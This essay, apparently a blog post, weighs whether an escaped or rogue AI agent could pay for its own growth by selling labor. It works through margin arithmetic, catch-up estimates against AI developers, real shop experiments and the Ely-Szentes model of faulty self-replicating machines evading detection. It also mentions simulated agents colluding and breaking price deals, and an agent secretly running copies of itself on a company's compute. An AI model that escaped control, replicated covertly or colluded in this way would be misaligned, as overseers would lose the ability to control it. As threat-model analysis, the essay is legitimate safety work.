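An agent with a thin margin can still grow fast until it runs short of jobs. An agent that started with $1,000 and earned a sixth of its capital every week would have about $3 million after a year. To keep all of that money in use, it would need 505,000 jobs a week at $7 each. Clients would have to pay it about a quarter of what Fiverr's customers spend on projects under $1,000, and nine weeks later the agent would need all of that spending. Long before then, it would have to cut its prices or accept less profitable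 work. Once it has all the jobs it can win, extra capital earns nothing. Fifty jobs a week at a profit of $1 each bring in $50, whether the agent has $300 or $300,000. Making copies of itself wouldn't help, because the copies would bid against one another for the same clients.

Qu and colleagues give the example of a self-funding agent that earns $5 from a job such as designing a poster and pays 75 cents in running costs. If it reinvested everything weekly and never ran out of clients, its money would grow almost sevenfold each week. This assumes the client has no cheaper way to get a poster. If an official product could make one for 75 cents, most of the $4.25 profit would disappear.

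An agent can also have too little capital to grow. If it spends $105 a week to stay in operation and earns a weekly return of one-sixth, it needs $630 to break even. OpenLife's starting balance of $600 would have fallen $30 short. At a return of 1 percent a week, the agent would need $10,500.

Losses matter more when margins are thin. If a closed account or a lost server costs the agent half its money, it has to double what remains to recover. That takes five or six weeks at a return of one-sixth, but about 16 months at 1 percent. The agent could spread its money across many accounts to make each loss smaller, but every new account would start without reviews.

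### Catching up with developers

Xu and Shulman compare an escaped AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, 1/10,000 of the fund's size. They write that even with a "2x higher yearly growth rate" than the fund, the employee would need 13 years to catch up. A commenter called Hoagy assumed growth of 10 percent for the employee and 5 percent for the fund, and got 189 years.

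If the employee grows at rate e and the fund at rate d, the time to catch up is:

years = ln(starting gap) / ln((1 + e) / (1 + d))

Xu and Shulman's answer requires the employee's fortune to double every year relative to the fund's, which gives ln(10,000) / ln 2, or 13.3 years. With Hoagy's rates, the fortune grows by only 4.8 percent a year relative to the fund's (1.10/1.05), and the exact answer is 198 years. Hoagy got 189 by rounding the relative growth up to 5 percent.

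Hoagy's reading is closer to what a doubled growth rate normally means. On that reading, catching up takes more than 13.3 years however fast the fund grows, because the employee gains on the fund by a factor of (1 + 2d)/(1 + d) each year, which is always less than 2. If the fund grew by 50 percent a year and the employee by 100 percent, catching up would take 32 years.

Xu and Shulman also argue that the employee's money is the wrong measure, because an employee's knowledge of the fund's trading strategies may be worth closer to 10 percent of the fund's value. Closing a tenfold gap would take 3.3 years on their reading and 49 years on Hoagy's. But the employee would have to sell that knowledge or trade on it, as an escaped AI might sell its weights, and the proceeds would not count as labor earnings in either case.

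AI developers have recently grown much faster than any hedge fund. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, or growth of about 5.2 percent a week. An agent growing by 1 percent a week would multiply its money by 1.7 in a year, so the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to the agent's money would grow eightfold. An agent growing by a sixth each week would gain on Anthropic, but it would run out of jobs while it was still tiny. By the time it needed a quarter of Fiverr's small projects, it would be spending only $3 million a week, or 0.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

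Anthropic can't keep growing fourteenfold every year. But developers can also raise money from investors, and Hoagy points out that new capital can change a fund's size much faster than its returns do. An anonymous agent would struggle to attract such investment.

The gap matters most for training. Rohlf expects legitimate work to pay for computing and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a narrow purpose), but probably not for training new models. A frontier training run costs $100 million at the low end, so an agent making $1 of profit per job would need 100 million jobs to pay for one. Safety researchers who debated autonomous replication in 2024 also expected rogue agents to struggle to compete with developers that have far more computing power.

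An agent that falls behind in this way may eventually fail to cover its running costs too, unless it keeps switching to newer open-weight models. A forum post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, argues that agents could improve without expensive training by developing better tools and strategies, then passing them on to their descendants. This could raise an agent's earnings for a while, but companies that run many agents can also develop tools this way and have more money to spend on it.

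Another commenter on Xu and Shulman's post, Donald Hobson, objected to measuring power by resources at all, because an agent could steal money from a much larger company or sabotage it without first earning a comparable amount. This is a good reason not to treat a slow-growing agent as harmless, but it does not concern labor earnings.

### Agents that ran shops

In several experiments, AI agents have tried to earn money from real customers. Most lost money, though usually for reasons that had little to do with competition from AI developers.

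In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and emailed Andon Labs when the shelves needed restocking. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another agent as manager, in which the shop rarely had a losing week. On one good day the shop took in $408.75, bringing its total for the quarter to $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000.

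The agents still needed a lot of help. People approved purchases, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, including a planned onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law. The manager approved about eight requests to be lenient with customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful. One of the most effective changes was to make the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

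The table shows three other attempts. The vending machine figures come from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and the café figures come from Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). The writer is an agent that blogs under the name samiopenlife.

| | Income | Spending or result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven office vending machines, by August 2025 | More than $14,000 | No agent made a meaningful profit | Helped with orders, restocked the machines and intervened regularly |
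| A café in Stockholm, first month of 2026 operation | $5,700 | More than $16,000 | Made and served all the food and drink |
| An agent that writes essays, 79 days in 2026 | $50 | $2,370 | Paid for its API calls |

One vending machine agent mistakenly sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The café's agent, Mona, obtained permits and hired baristas but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs, which also ran the café, blamed the agent's limited memory for the excess orders and hoped that much of the early spending went to setup.

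Novelty brought in some of the café's early income. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days, including $952 from a customer who wanted to give away coffee and $317 from a start-up that paid to rename a pastry. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

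Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco on the same principle, and an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for it. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that this shop was also losing money in September, though its staff were happy.

These shops provide almost no evidence about competition from official products, because those products can't supply coffee or soda. The agents running the shops failed because they made poor decisions or attracted too few customers. Better models could make better decisions, so the losses are weak evidence that future agents will be unable to support themselves.

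AI models already show better business judgment in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the test as a simulated year of running a vending machine, with unreliable suppliers and daily fees. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, Futurism reports, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Claude's growth was equivalent to doubling its balance about every 13 weeks. However, the customers were simulated, and no person had to restock the machine.

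A version with several rival machines comes closer to testing competition. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, the kind of undercutting Bertrand described. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, so competition did not eliminate profits. But the test included no seller like an AI developer, which is established, has customers' trust and can supply the same thing more cheaply.

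### Agents that had to pay their own way

The essay-writing agent is more comparable to a rogue agent because it sells something that official products also produce. Its income covered about 2 percent of its costs, which averaged $30 a day. In a later post, samiopenlife acknowledges that someone else pays for the API calls and that attempts to change this have not yet succeeded. Competition may have contributed to the low income, because anyone can have a chatbot write an essay. But the agent also had few readers and no established way to charge them, so its accounts don't show how much of the shortfall came from competition.

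The Automaton template, which makes an agent stop when its wallet is empty, led to a much larger experiment in early 2026. Its creator, Sigil Wen, said thousands of agents were already running and used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). The agents were trying to make money from prediction markets and online software.

These figures describe spending, and thousands of agents could run for a while on their owners' money without earning anything. Winnings from prediction markets are not labor earnings either. A later count of surviving agents would be misleading because it would leave out those that ran out of money. A useful test would record what each agent, including those that failed, earned from clients and what those clients would have paid for an official product.

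### Whether buyers can stop machines from spreading

The analysis so far assumes that the agent must pay for its growth out of its own profits. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines can multiply at their owners' expense.

In the model, firms use machines and electricity to produce goods. Each machine's software has a number, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to copy itself, and the rest becomes goods for people. If h is 1 for every machine, each one replaces itself once and people get as much as the economy can provide. If a software error creates a few machines with an h of 1.01, those machines make 1 percent too many copies.

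If buyers can see exactly what h is, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines. A firm that owns a faulty machine then gains nothing from its extra copies, so it gives the machine less electricity, and the machine makes no more than one copy. Ely and Szentes prove that prices can contain faulty machines in this way. But if all machines sold for the same price, the faulty ones would still spread, even if buyers could see h.

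If buyers can't see h at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. The faulty machines then multiply by 1.01 each generation and displace the others, until machines with an even higher h displace them. This ends only when there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and nothing is left for people to consume.

The more surprising result concerns buyers who can see h almost perfectly. They observe how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most a in either direction. A normal machine never produces a reading above 1 + a, so a higher reading gives a faulty one away. Even if people destroy all the copies whenever that happens, a faulty machine multiplies each generation by:

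h × G(1 + a − h)

G is the probability that the error is small enough to hide the fault. Suppose a is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, with almost none close to 0.1. A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies gets caught 12.5 percent of the time, so its line dies out. One that makes 1 percent too many gets caught only 0.5 percent of the time, so its numbers grow by about 0.5 percent per generation. Because a small enough fault always goes undetected often enough to spread, Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable outcome is one in which people consume nothing.

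The theorem does not show how long this takes. In the example, the faulty machines need about 140 generations to double their numbers. If the errors were a tenth as large, the fastest-growing faulty machines would need about 14,000. The result also depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, machines that made 1 percent too many copies would get caught 5 percent of the time, so they would die out.

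A more important difference from these machines is that a rogue agent selling its work has no owner to bear its losses. In the model, a firm keeps supplying electricity to a wasteful machine at a loss because it can't identify the fault. A rogue agent that spends more than its clients pay shrinks, even if nobody knows what it is. Its clients also receive a finished translation or program, whereas buyers in the model receive copies of the machine itself. The model better fits an agent that works inside a company and secretly uses some of the company's computing to run copies of itself.

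Still, the model helps show that clients can demand an anonymity discount only from sellers they recognize as anonymous. A rogue agent that convincingly posed as an ordinary reseller could avoid the discount, but if competition had brought prices down to its costs, it would still have no profit to pay for growth.
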